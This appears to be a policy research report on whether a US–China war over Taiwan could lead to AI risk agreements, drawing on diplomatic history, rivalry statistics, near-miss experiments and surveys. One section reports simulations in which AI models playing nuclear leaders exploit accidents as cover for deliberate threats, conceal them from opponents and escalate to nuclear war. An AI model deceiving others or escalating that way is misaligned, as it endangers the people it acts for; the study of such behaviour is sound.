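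### The suspensions of 2022–24

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Within days Beijing cut off contacts on several subjects, including military matters and climate change, as Knickmeyer, Rising and Miller (2022) reported in *China cuts off vital U.S. contacts over Pelosi Taiwan visit*. It cancelled planned talks between theatre commanders, annual defence policy talks and maritime safety meetings. The two sides had agreed to hold the maritime meetings in 1998, after an earlier Taiwan crisis, but the meetings stopped when they were most needed. The suspension of climate talks is a bad sign for AI, because Beijing suspended them even though both governments call climate change a common danger. Beijing allowed the climate talks to resume after Biden and Xi met that November.

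Military contacts took longer to resume. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington called it a spy balloon, while Beijing said it was a civilian airship blown off course. The secretary of state, Antony Blinken, had already postponed a trip to Beijing. After the shootdown the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused the call. China's new defence minister refused to meet Austin in Singapore that June because the United States had sanctioned him.

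Biden and Xi agreed to restore the military contacts at a summit in California in November 2023, 15 months after Pelosi's visit, but created little that was new. Earlier that month, the two governments had held their first formal talks on nuclear arms control in almost five years. Beijing broke these off eight months later, according to The Spokesman-Review's *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, blamed US arms sales to Taiwan and said the United States would have to respect China's "core interests" for talks to resume. The State Department replied that tying nuclear talks to Taiwan made an arms race more likely.

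In November 2024 China's defence minister declined to meet the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, in Laos, again citing arms sales to Taiwan. Military Times (2024) reported that a senior American official doubted this was the real reason, because China had given so many different reasons in recent years. The refusal came within days of Xi and Biden's Lima statement on AI and nuclear weapons. Xi was evidently willing to make a declaration in person while his government refused the lower-level talks in which officials might have worked out what it meant.

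### Contact as a penalty

The table covers these crises and two American arms sales to Taiwan that led to similar suspensions.

| Crisis | Contact withheld | How long | New agreement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan Strait, 1995–96 | Beijing recalled its ambassador and suspended some talks | About 4 months for the ambassador | Maritime safety meetings, 1998 |
| Belgrade bombing, 1999 | Beijing suspended military contacts and other talks | About 8 months for senior defence talks | Compensation only |
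| EP-3 collision, 2001 | Washington restricted military contacts | 20 months for senior defence talks | Possibly the defence hotline, 2008 |
| Arms sale, October 2008 | Beijing suspended some military exchanges | At least 4 months | None |
| Arms sale, January 2010 | Beijing suspended military exchanges and put off a visit by Gates | About a year for the visit | None |
| Encounters at sea and in the air, 2009–14 | None | – | Rules of behaviour, 2014 |
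| Pelosi's visit, August 2022 | Beijing cut military, climate and other talks | 3 months for climate, at least 15 for military talks | None |
| Balloon, February 2023 | Washington postponed a visit, and Beijing refused calls | 4 months for the visit, at least 9 for the defence ministers | None |
| Arms sales, July 2024 | Beijing halted arms control talks | Until at least January 2025 | None |
| Arms sales, November 2024 | Beijing refused a meeting of defence ministers | 11 months | None |

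Beijing withheld contact in eight of the ten crises, including all six that were about Taiwan. The Diplomat (2022) called this China's long-standing "go-to response" to American policy on Taiwan. The United States has also withheld contact, suspending military contacts after the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989. It did not resume them until late 1993, a longer break than any in the table.

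One or two of the four military incidents led to a new agreement, compared with one of the six disputes over Taiwan. This is weak evidence that incidents are more likely to produce agreements, because there are so few cases and some doubt about what caused the agreements. More strikingly, the two fatal accidents led to long breaks in contact, while the nonfatal encounters caused no break and preceded the 2014 rules. If AI incidents follow the same pattern, a near miss between a drone and a ship would be better for talks than a fatal collision.

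Contact usually resumed because the leaders wanted a summit. China received Gates in January 2011, days before President Hu Jintao's state visit to Washington, and restored the military talks at Xi's meeting with Biden in 2023. The American official Kurt Campbell wrote in 2005 that security ties between the two countries could follow the wider relationship but not lead it. If so, an AI agreement after a war would have to wait until both leaders wanted better relations for other reasons.

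Beijing does not always react the same way, though. In December 2025 Washington approved arms sales to Taiwan worth more than $11.1 billion. China's foreign ministry strongly condemned them, Wang Panpan (2026) reports in *美媒：美国防部副部长“执着于访华”，都尚未成功*, written for China's state-run Global Times. But Xi still received Trump in May 2026, and the two governments later agreed on the AI dialogue and incident channel. Beijing may have chosen a more limited penalty. Wang Panpan relays an American news report that China had refused for months to invite Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy.

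American and Chinese forces did not fire on each other in any of the disputes in the table. Beijing suspended climate talks over a politician's visit, so it would very likely suspend an AI dialogue during a blockade of Taiwan or a battle over it. An incident channel might survive if it stayed separate from the dialogue and needed no meetings.

### How Chinese officials and scholars see hotlines

American officials usually treat a hotline as a safety measure that two countries need most when relations are bad, while Chinese officials have more often treated it as something that good relations make possible. In 2011 Chen Zhou, a researcher at the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, said that Western militaries see transparency as the way to build trust, whereas China's military sees trust as the condition for transparency. An American study that Kan cites found the same difference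 in 1999. The Pentagon wanted to start with practical contacts between officers and work up to strategic agreement, while the Chinese military wanted strategic agreement first.

Some Chinese officers also see a drawback in making encounters safer. If American pilots know that a near collision will end in a telephone call, they may fly closer to China's coast. Campbell argued in 2014 that China deters by creating doubt, so the less American forces know about its military, the more cautious they will be. Campbell is American, but his reading fits what Chinese officers said at the 2010 safety talks. They said no collision could be an accident, because the Americans would be at fault for being there. Chinese officers who reasoned this way after a near miss involving AI would demand that American forces leave the area, and might see no need for rules about AI.

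Others disagree. Liang Guanglie, then the defence minister, acknowledged in the same year that accidents could cause military tension, comparing them to a gun going off while someone cleans it. Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has a similar worry about AI. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026), published less than three weeks before Bessent proposed the incident channel, she warns that a government could mistake a false alarm or an unintended cyber operation for a deliberate attack and have little time to find out. She suggests starting with emergency contact points in each country's relevant agencies. Yet she too thinks that progress in official talks depends on some mutual confidence, and she asks both sides to avoid new sanctions just before a meeting. A war would remove that confidence and most of the restraint on sanctions.

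A hotline can also serve as an excuse for doing less. In *中国拒绝美鹰派副防长访华？* (Hu 2026), Hu Xijin, a nationalist commentator and former editor of the Global Times, doubts the American report about Colby but argues that the relationship hardly needs such a visit anyway, because the defence ministers have met and the two countries have a military hotline. He adds that more military exchanges would do no harm.

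### The Cuban analogy in Beijing

Beall recalls telling a Chinese counterpart in Beijing in the spring of 2026 that the United States and the Soviet Union had needed more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build up nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

The remark came from one unnamed person and may have been a joke, but it points to a real difference in how the two sides tell the story of the Cuban missile crisis. Americans who cite the crisis usually end the story in 1963, with the hotline and the test ban, or in 1972, with the first limits on strategic arms. A Chinese official is likely to continue it to 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up. Xi has made his party study that collapse as a warning. Most historians blame it on economic failure, nationalism in the Soviet republics and Gorbachev's political reforms. Arms control,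 if anything, saved Moscow money. But a leader who thinks Gorbachev conceded too much to Washington will not want to copy him.

Chinese leaders accused Khrushchev of recklessness for putting missiles in Cuba and of surrender for removing them. In July 1963 the Chinese government denounced the test ban as a fraud meant to preserve the nuclear powers' monopoly. The suspicion had some basis in Kennedy's own hopes for the treaty. China's leaders could see limits on AI training the same way if the United States proposed them while its models were ahead.

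However, the Chinese experts and officials whom Beall met complained about American export controls but then asked to move the conversation from competition to managing risk. The Soviet example need not deter them from accepting an alert line. It is a stronger argument against admitting inspectors, which Gorbachev agreed to do in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

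## Statistical studies of rivalry, war and arms control

Historians remember the crises that led to famous agreements or failures, so the cases they cite are a biased sample. Political scientists have tried to avoid this bias by listing every long rivalry, or every arms control agreement, over about two centuries and examining what had changed shortly before a rivalry ended or two enemies signed an agreement. Their results give the catalyst thesis some support, but most of the upheavals they study are unlike a war over Taiwan.

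### Shocks and the end of rivalries

An enduring rivalry is a pair of states that keep threatening or fighting each other for decades. Diehl and Goertz, in *War and Peace in International Rivalry*, identify 1,166 rivalries since 1816 and classify 63 of them as enduring, including the US–Soviet and India–Pakistan rivalries.

In *The Initiation and Termination of Enduring Rivalries* (1995), Goertz and Diehl had already studied what ends such rivalries. They expected rivalries to stay stable until something dramatic changed their surroundings. They compared when rivalries began and ended with the dates of five kinds of political shock: world wars, territorial changes, shifts in the international distribution of power, civil wars and new states becoming independent. They concluded that shocks were "a modest necessary condition" for rivalries to begin and end. World wars, civil wars and independence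 had the strongest effects.

A condition is necessary if the result never happens without it, and sufficient if the result always follows it. In the invented numbers below, a shock is almost necessary but far from sufficient. Each unit is one rivalry in one year.

| | Rivalry ended | Rivalry continued | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after a shock | 18 | 982 | 1,000 |
| At other times | 2 | 998 | 1,000 |

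Here 90 percent of endings came soon after a shock, and a shock made an ending nine times as likely. Yet 98 percent of the time the rivalry continued after the shock, so anyone who expected a particular shock to end a particular rivalry would almost always be wrong. A result like this would still support the catalyst thesis, which requires only that endings be more likely after a shock, as a comparison of the two rows shows.

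A condition can also look necessary only because it is common. If shocks are so common that 90 percent of all years fall soon after one, about 90 percent of rivalries will end soon after a shock even if shocks have no effect. Goertz and Diehl's broad list of shocks increases this risk. They partly guarded against it with event history analysis, which also counts the years in which a rivalry could have ended but did not.

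The bigger difficulty is that a Taiwan war might not be a shock in their sense. Their shocks are mostly changes in the world around a rivalry, whereas armed disputes between the rivals make up the rivalry itself. A standoff or short clash in the Taiwan Strait would probably be recorded as one more dispute in the rivalry. A war that drew in most of Asia might count as a world war, but world wars have often ended rivalries by destroying one of the governments. France and Germany, for example, stopped being rivals after the Allies had occupied and divided Germany. Neither the United States nor China could destroy the other's government without risking its own destruction.

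Studies of this kind also look for the end of a rivalry, which is a bigger change than the catalyst thesis requires. The United States and the Soviet Union remained rivals for more than 25 years after the Cuban missile crisis, so a dataset of rivalry endings would record no effect from the crisis, even though the hotline and the test ban followed it. A war over Taiwan could likewise lead to a hotline for AI and leave the rivalry as bitter as before.

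### Domestic politics and the age of a rivalry

The political scientist Scott Bennett tested several explanations of how long rivalries last in *Integrating and testing models of rivalry duration* (1998), using 63 enduring rivalries. He estimated how different conditions change the hazard rate, the chance that a rivalry still going at the start of a period ends during it. If 50 rivalries are still going at the start of a year and two end during it, the hazard rate for that year is 4 percent.

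Bennett used a Weibull model, in which the hazard after *t* years is

h(t) = λp·t^(p − 1).

The number λ sets the overall level of the hazard, and p determines how it changes with age. If p is above 1, rivalries become more likely to end as they get older, as Bennett found. Other conditions, such as a regime change, scale the hazard up or down, and their values can change from year to year.

Bennett found that domestic politics and issue salience (how much the rivals care about what they are disputing) were the most likely causes of a rivalry ending. The results for political shocks and security threats depended on how Bennett measured them, and some relationships differed between rivalries before and after the Second World War. This weakens Goertz and Diehl's finding but does not refute it.

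The importance of salience is discouraging in Taiwan's case, because Beijing treats the island as a core interest and a war that left its status unsettled would be unlikely to make either side care about it less. The effect of age looks more encouraging, since the United States and China have been at odds for most of the time since 1949. But the rivalry will grow older with or without a war, so this effect doesn't support the catalyst thesis.

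Even if a war made the US–China rivalry more likely to end, the effect might be small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rivalry has a 4 percent chance of ending each year and a war raises this by half, to 6 percent. If those rates stayed constant, the chance of the rivalry ending within three years would rise from about 12 percent to 17 percent.

All such results depend on which pairs of states count as rivals. Cox (2010), in *Why Enduring Rivalries Do—or Don't—End*, reports that the number of rivalries ranges from 34 to 290 depending on the definition. Colaresi, Rasler and Thompson compared six datasets and found only 23 rivalries that appeared in all six. Cox adds that changing the period under study can lead to contradictory conclusions. Bennett avoided one distortion by treating two states as rivals only once they had had enough disputes to qualify. Without that rule, no rivalry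 in the data could have ended early, and a rivalry's age would have seemed to matter more than it does.

Cox argues that for a rivalry to end, a government has to fail both abroad and at home. The combination discredits the people who favour confrontation and gives more power to those who want to negotiate. He compares pairs of rivalries that share a country, such as Israel's rivalries with Egypt and Syria. Both Arab states lost to Israel in 1967, attacked it together in 1973 and then signed disengagement agreements with it, but only Egypt went on to make peace. Because both fought in the same wars, the wars alone cannot explain the difference. But Syria's disengagement agreement lasted for decades without a peace treaty, which suggests that a narrow agreement can follow a war even when the larger dispute continues.

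A Taiwan war would almost certainly bring economic trouble to both countries, and this may affect the chances of an AI agreement as much as the fighting would. In *The politics of peace*, an MIT doctoral dissertation, Clary finds that economic crises give leaders a reason to conciliate rivals, unless others in government can block them. In Washington, the risk of being blocked would favour modest agreements, because a president can open an alert line without Congress, but a treaty on AI training would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

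### When adversaries sign arms control agreements

Vaynman's data are more relevant to this question because they track agreements rather than the ends of rivalries. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which is fewer than one a year and only slightly more than the number of wars between states. Her definition includes measures against accidental war as well as limits on weapons. Some of the least demanding AI risk agreements, such as an alert line between militaries, would therefore resemble agreements already in the data.

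In her 2014 dissertation on agreements from 1816 to 2007, Vaynman found that leadership change and unrest each made an agreement more likely. She used her Adversarial Agreements Dataset to compare pairs of states that signed an agreement with pairs that did not. She counted changes of leader or cabinet as leadership change, and demonstrations, riots and strikes as unrest. Her logit models estimate how each factor changes the odds of an agreement while holding other factors constant.

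This is the best statistical evidence that arms control agreements become more likely after a crisis, but the crises it covers are domestic. Such agreements are also so rare that one would remain unlikely even if upheaval doubled the odds. If two states had a 2 percent chance of signing one in a normal year, doubling the odds would raise the chance to just under 4 percent.

The effect of war is harder to estimate. Vaynman's data account for militarised disputes between the two states, but these range from threats and shows of force to full-scale war, so a single estimate for all of them cannot isolate the effect of war. Holding other factors constant creates a further problem. If a war brings down a government and the new leaders sign an agreement, a model that separates the effect of new leaders from the effect of conflict will attribute the agreement to the change of leaders. A forecast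 of whether an agreement would follow a Taiwan war must include both effects.

Many agreements in the data also followed wars because the winners imposed them on the losers, a reason that would not apply to the United States and China. Vaynman includes, for example, the 1919 Treaty of Versailles, which limited the German army to 100,000 men. A simple count of agreements after wars would mix imposed terms with bargains that either government could refuse.

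Vaynman devotes part of a chapter of her book to the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, which she calls "a risk after war". In January 1977 Egyptians rioted over food prices, and that May Israeli voters replaced the Labor party, which had led every government since independence, with Menachem Begin's Likud. Sadat flew to Jerusalem in November. The timing fits Vaynman's theory that upheaval makes enemies more willing to risk an intrusive agreement. But the two disengagement agreements came before the riots and the election, so the 1973 war seems to have been enough for those more limited steps.

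From 2007 to 2009, researchers in Tübingen also collected data on smaller agreements on confidence-building. The University of Tübingen's *CBM Dataset Manual* includes an accompanying list of rivalries. Comparing the dates of these agreements with those of crises would be a fairer test of whether scares lead to alert lines than any study of how rivalries end.

### Which agreements last

An agreement signed in the relief after a ceasefire is of little use if it collapses at the next incident. The American political scientist Virginia Page Fortna studied this problem in *Peace Time* (2004), using 48 ceasefires in wars between states after the Second World War. She also estimated a hazard, here the chance that fighting would resume.

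Fortna found that peace lasted longer where the agreement included a demilitarised zone, peacekeepers, a guarantee from an outside power or a joint commission to settle disputes. Agreements that dealt only with arms control did not make peace last longer. The terms still mattered after Fortna allowed for conditions that make renewed war more or less likely, such as earlier conflict between the two states. This counts against the sceptics' argument that strong terms merely show that both sides already wanted peace.

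Her sample includes only wars in which the shooting had already stopped, so it can't show whether enemies will agree on strong terms. It does suggest which AI measures would be worth including in a ceasefire over Taiwan. If a Chinese drone fired on an American ship a month after the fighting ended, a joint commission could examine the evidence before either navy fired back. A promise to use fewer drones would help less in that situation. The outside guarantee would be hard to arrange, because no third country could credibly promise to restrain both sides.

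European agreements on conventional weapons since 1919 also suggest that keeping arms out of a place is easier than limiting a great power's whole arsenal. The Åland Islands in the Baltic have been demilitarised since 1921, and UN peacekeepers still patrol a buffer zone in Cyprus. By contrast, Hitler renounced his naval agreement with Britain in 1939, four years after signing it, and Russia withdrew in 2023 from the treaty that had limited tanks and aircraft across Europe since 1990. There are exceptions. The ceasefire terms for eastern Ukraine failed even though international monitors watched the front line, and the 1987 missile treaty had eliminated the missiles it covered long before the United States left it in 2019.

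Governments probably find it easier to keep out of places they don't badly need, so the difference may depend more on the stakes than on the type of agreement. That would not be encouraging for AI agreements, because a limit on training would restrict something both countries regard as a source of national power. A ban on autonomous weapons around a few islands would be more like the Åland agreement.

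A war over Taiwan might not end in a peace treaty. Fazal finds in *The Fall and Rise of Peace Treaties* that states have used peace treaties to end wars with one another far less often since 1950. If a Taiwan war ended only in an armistice, as the Korean War did, the US and China would have to negotiate any AI risk agreement separately, and neither could trade a concession on AI for something else in a general settlement.

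### Rivals with nuclear weapons

The largest gap in the statistics is the lack of long wars between nuclear-armed great powers like the United States and China. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and only three of the 36 possible pairs have openly fought while both had them: China and the Soviet Union in 1969, India and Pakistan several times since 1999, and India and China in 2020, when their soldiers killed each other with clubs and stones. None of these conflicts came close to a long war between great powers. Any statistical estimate of how such a war would affect the chance of an agreement therefore has to rely on wars in which at least one side had no nuclear weapons.

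This could bias the estimate in either direction. Nuclear weapons give enemies a stronger reason to prevent accidents, but they also prevent the complete defeats after which winners have dictated terms.

Vaynman's dissertation data end in 2007, long before any government made an agreement on AI. The weapons they cover mostly belonged to the governments that signed the agreements, whereas private companies train the leading American AI models and most of the leading Chinese ones. A president who agreed to limit training would have to impose the limit on companies that had just helped fight the war, and past arms control offers few similar cases.

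## Experiments and simulations on near misses and military AI

In an experiment, researchers decide which participants hear about a scare and what they hear, so they can test whether a different explanation changes the reaction. Historical cases can't show how a leader would have reacted to the same scare with a different explanation. But the participants in these experiments are students, cadets, survey respondents or AI models, and none of them has to govern a country at war.

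### How people read a near miss

The catalyst thesis depends on near misses making people more careful, but Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University found that they often make people less careful. Their 2008 paper, *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argues that organisations learn from obvious failures but find it harder to learn from failures that only luck prevented. In one experiment, students chose the daily operations of a simulated vehicle whose wheels could be damaged, and their pay depended on the results. All of them saw data on past failures, but only some also read about earlier near misses. Those who read about the near misses made riskier choices, because people tended to count the near misses as successes.

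Participants in the 2008 research also rated a manager whose decision had ended in a near miss as highly as one whose decision had succeeded. If naval superiors judge the same way, a commander whose AI system almost sank the wrong ship could get a good evaluation, and a head of government might never hear the episode described as a problem.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimate the next danger and take more risks, while people who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more precautions. The pattern appeared in decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

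In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls the two interpretations of a near miss "resilient" and "vulnerable". If a few trees stop a mudslide just short of a house, the owner can conclude, respectively, that the house is safe or that only the trees saved it. Dillon believes that near misses change how dangerous a hazard feels, rather than how likely people think it is. Accurate figures may therefore not be enough to make people act. A president who is told that a warning system has a 2 percent chance of failing each month may feel safer after a harmless failure, even if the figure stays the same.

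Dillon's summary compares people who heard an alarming account of a near miss with people who heard a reassuring one, but the post-crisis window in the catalyst thesis requires people to be more cautious than they would have been without any near miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 percent of residents would evacuate if they had heard of no near miss, 35 percent after a reassuring account and 50 percent after an alarming one. The alarming account would then raise evacuation by 15 percentage points compared with the reassuring one, but no more people would evacuate than if they had heard of no near miss.

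Expert advisers may not protect a leader from complacency. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found that people prepared less for a storm if they knew of an earlier one that had spared them by luck. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that this research found the effect among professional risk experts as well as the public.

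The evidence from real storms is less clear. Dillon describes a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes that threatened South Carolina in 1996. The first, Bertha, turned away and struck North Carolina after some South Carolinians had left home. When Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions about whether to leave. National leaders in a war would also face a real threat, which might make them less complacent than someone reading about an imaginary storm.

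Another difference from war is that a hurricane has no intentions. Someone who feels vulnerable after a storm buys shutters or leaves earlier next time. A government that feels vulnerable after an enemy drone almost hits its flagship can seek an agreement, but it can also attack the drone's base or build more drones of its own. The hurricane experiments suggest when leaders would feel a need to act, but they give little indication of whether leaders would seek an agreement.

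### What a leader would hear

Suppose a Chinese drone locks onto an American destroyer without orders during a blockade of Taiwan, and its operator cancels the attack with four seconds left. The operator's commander could truthfully report either that human supervision had worked as planned, or that the operator had been about to leave the console and 300 sailors had survived by chance. Only the second report would give Xi a reason to want new safeguards.

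The commander has good reasons to send the first account, because it protects his career and his weapons programme and avoids foreign questions about how the drone works. An account of the Soviet submarine B-59 could likewise praise the crew's discipline and leave out the officer who happened to block the ladder.

Washington would probably receive a more alarming version, since its own sailors had almost died. Dillon leaves open which interpretation prevails when people with both kinds of experience decide together. Two governments would find it even harder to agree on one, and if Bidgood is right about the importance of leaders' earlier beliefs, each leader would tend to accept the version that supported the policy he already preferred. If Beijing felt that its system had proved safe while Washington felt that it had narrowly escaped an attack, the near miss would lead only Washington to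 want safeguards.

### How well people catch an AI system's mistakes

The understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen would keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Its value depends partly on whether those people notice when the AI is wrong. People can rely too much on a machine's advice (automation bias) or reject it even when it is good (algorithm aversion).

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested both on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After answering, they usually received a recommendation from what they believed was either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The study compared them with 702 university-educated people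 aged 25 or under from a nine-country survey that used the same task in 2022.

The main comparison used the easier aircraft, which participants could identify for themselves. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the rounds analysed, which included many where the AI was right, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. For rounds with wrong advice alone, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, whether a machine or a person, had been extensively tested.

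Cadets rejected correct AI advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4 percent of rounds compared with 45.1 percent. These figures probably overstate their distrust. The paper describes its analysis as covering rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but it counts 516 rounds for the cadets, close to the 524 expected if it included every easier round with AI advice. Many of the supposed rejections may therefore come from cadets who kept a first answer that was already correct.

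An 8 percent error rate is less encouraging over a whole war than for a single decision. If AI systems made 50 wrong identifications and officers had an independent 8 percent chance of accepting each, they would have about a 98 percent chance of accepting at least one. A rule requiring human approval would prevent many accidents, but not all. It would also make the cause of the remaining accidents harder to establish, because an officer would have approved the attack that the AI recommended.

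The rate in a real war could be higher or lower. The cadets were students who took part for a small amount of course credit, and their mistakes put no lives at risk. Serving officers have more experience, but in a war they would also be tired and afraid, and might have orders to trust the system. The sample included no Chinese officers. The three years between the two surveys could also explain part of the gap, because people had become more familiar with AI by 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue, however, that this familiarity mattered little for recognising aircraft.

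### Public opinion in the United States, China and Taiwan

Leaders who want an agreement after a war would have to consider public opinion, an American president more than Xi. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries between January and March 2026. They registered their hypotheses beforehand, which makes it harder to present a chance result as a prediction. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI and how far they agreed with statements about AI and war.

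The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 is the most favourable view of a use or the strongest agreement with a statement.

| Use or statement | United States | China | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.22 | 5.50 | 5.40 |
| AI identifies possible targets for air strikes | 4.85 | 5.41 | 5.38 |
| An AI defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention | 4.31 | 4.98 | 5.06 |
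| All six military uses combined | 4.88 | 5.39 | 5.30 |
| Machines should never decide on life and death without human control | 6.05 | 5.49 | 5.71 |
| We risk losing control over our lives as AI takes over decisions | 5.27 | 4.20 | 5.11 |
| Unchecked AI could threaten humanity's existence | 5.59 | 4.89 | 5.33 |
| War is sometimes necessary to protect the country's interests | 5.04 | 5.54 | 4.39 |

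Chinese respondents were more favourable to military AI than Americans and less worried about AI in general. The largest difference, more than a point on the scale, was on losing control. Jungherr and colleagues found that people in different countries may use the scale differently, so they treat the national averages as approximate, and small gaps mean little. Some Chinese respondents may also have been reluctant to criticise their own military.

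Both publics nevertheless agreed that a human should control decisions about life and death, and both liked the fully autonomous weapon least of the six uses. So a rule requiring human approval would probably not be unpopular in either country. The question described a defensive system, and an autonomous weapon built for attack might have met more opposition. But people who support a rule for both sides could still doubt that the enemy would follow it. Asked in peacetime how far they trusted the other country to behave responsibly, Americans gave China 2.90 out of 7 and Chinese respondents gave the United States 3.22.

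Another result, from Jungherr and colleagues, seems to count against the catalyst thesis. People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more favourable to its military use, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Each extra point of perceived risk was associated with about a tenth of a point more support, after controlling for views on AI's benefits, attitudes to military force and other differences. One explanation the researchers offer is that people who think AI is powerful and expect rival countries to use it do not want their own military to go without it. If so, a frightening AI incident could increase support for an AI build-up as well as for limits.

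The survey measured each respondent's opinions only once, so it can show which attitudes are correlated but cannot show how a scare would change them. Its fieldwork also ended before the AI incidents of summer 2026.

Neither the cadet experiment nor the nine-country survey measured how people would react if an enemy's machine, rather than an enemy commander, killed their own sailors, or how they would feel about cooperating with a country they had recently fought. Both reactions would affect the audience costs of an agreement. If Americans thought a malfunction deserved less revenge than an order, a president could more easily accept China's explanation that a weapon had malfunctioned and negotiate. That explanation would not help much if Americans held Beijing responsible for deploying the weapon in either case.

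A government may also benefit if its rival fears that a machine could act by itself. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats can be more credible when they are backed by an automated system, because humans have less control over whether they are carried out. A leader who saw this as an advantage would have a reason to refuse an agreement on human control, even after a near miss.

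### Accidents in simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a strategy specialist at King's College London, had AI models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. He used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. The three models played 21 games, including one for each model against a copy of itself. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced what they intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

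The games also included accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to represent a technical failure, a misunderstanding or an unauthorised attack. Only the player whose move had changed knew it was an accident, so opponents could not tell accidents from deliberate attacks. At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of the games.

Some players tried to exploit their own accidents. One reasoned that its opponent might mistake an accidental escalation for part of a plan, and that this would give it cover for the deliberate nuclear threat it was about to make. Another expected to look like a "madman" and thought this might help. After an AI malfunction, a real government could make the same calculation and choose not to tell the other side, even if they had a working alert line. The near miss could then lead to further escalation because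 the other side would not know it was an accident.

Accidents also made deliberate risks worse. In two games, GPT-5.2 faced defeat as a deadline approached. It chose a final nuclear warning in one and a wider but limited nuclear campaign in the other, and accidents escalated both to all-out nuclear war. In games without a deadline, it had been so restrained that it lost every match against the other two models.

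Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, but no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest action the models took was to return to the starting position, in about 7 percent of turns. Human leaders behaved differently in the Cuban missile crisis, which ended with concessions by both sides. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that influenced Kennedy and Khrushchev. If the models do lack it, and Cohen is right that fear is what changes leaders' behaviour, these games cannot test his mechanism.

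In a 2024 study summarised by Payne, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same US–China crisis scenario. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the scenario's wording strongly affected the models' choices. This is a reason to worry about leaders who take advice from such models in a crisis, but it also makes the models a poor guide to what Trump or Xi would do without them.

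Payne's games also stopped once one side had won, so the players never had to decide whether to sign anything afterwards. An exercise with former American and Chinese officials could test that decision more directly. Every team would play through the same clash over Taiwan, but a third would have no AI incident, a third would have a near miss that both sides knew was a malfunction, and a third would have the same near miss without an explanation. The organisers would then offer every team two draft agreements, one for an alert line and one for inspections of data centres. If the catalyst thesis is right, the teams with a near miss would sign more often than the teams without one. The former officials would still know that nobody had died, and deaths are the part of a war that an exercise is least able to reproduce.

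## Accidents and AI scares that did or did not lead to agreements

Governments have also had scares in peacetime, from nuclear accidents, pollution and disease. In AI policy, a "warning shot" is an event that makes a larger future danger plain to leaders and the public, whether or not it does harm itself. Some warning shots have led to treaties within months, and others to no agreement. One seems to have helped bring Washington and Beijing back to AI talks in spring 2026. If scares can do this in peacetime, an agreement without a war is more likely than it looks, and the catalyst thesis holds only if a war would make one more likely still.

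### Five conditions

Past warning shots seem more likely to have led to international agreements when five conditions held: an existing institution had technical experts whom rival governments trusted; everyone could see what had caused the harm; the harm crossed borders; the main governments' interests aligned, or at least did not clash; and specialists had a solution ready. The last two conditions resemble Kingdon's streams of politics and solutions, while the other three matter mainly for agreements between countries.

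The accident at Three Mile Island met few of these conditions. On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure, which the operators made worse, partly melted a reactor core at the Pennsylvania power station. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. Several countries sent observers or reviewed their own emergency plans, but they negotiated no treaty. The harm had stayed inside the United States, and Americans could improve their own training and regulation without other countries' agreement. In 1984 and 1985, though, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published voluntary guidelines on warning neighbours of an accident and helping them respond.

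On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government admitted the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Government experts met at the IAEA in Vienna on 21 July and had drafted two conventions by 15 August. One requires a country to notify others quickly of an accident that could spread dangerous radiation across borders, and the other covers emergency help. IAEA members adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion, and the United States, the Soviet Union and China all signed that day.

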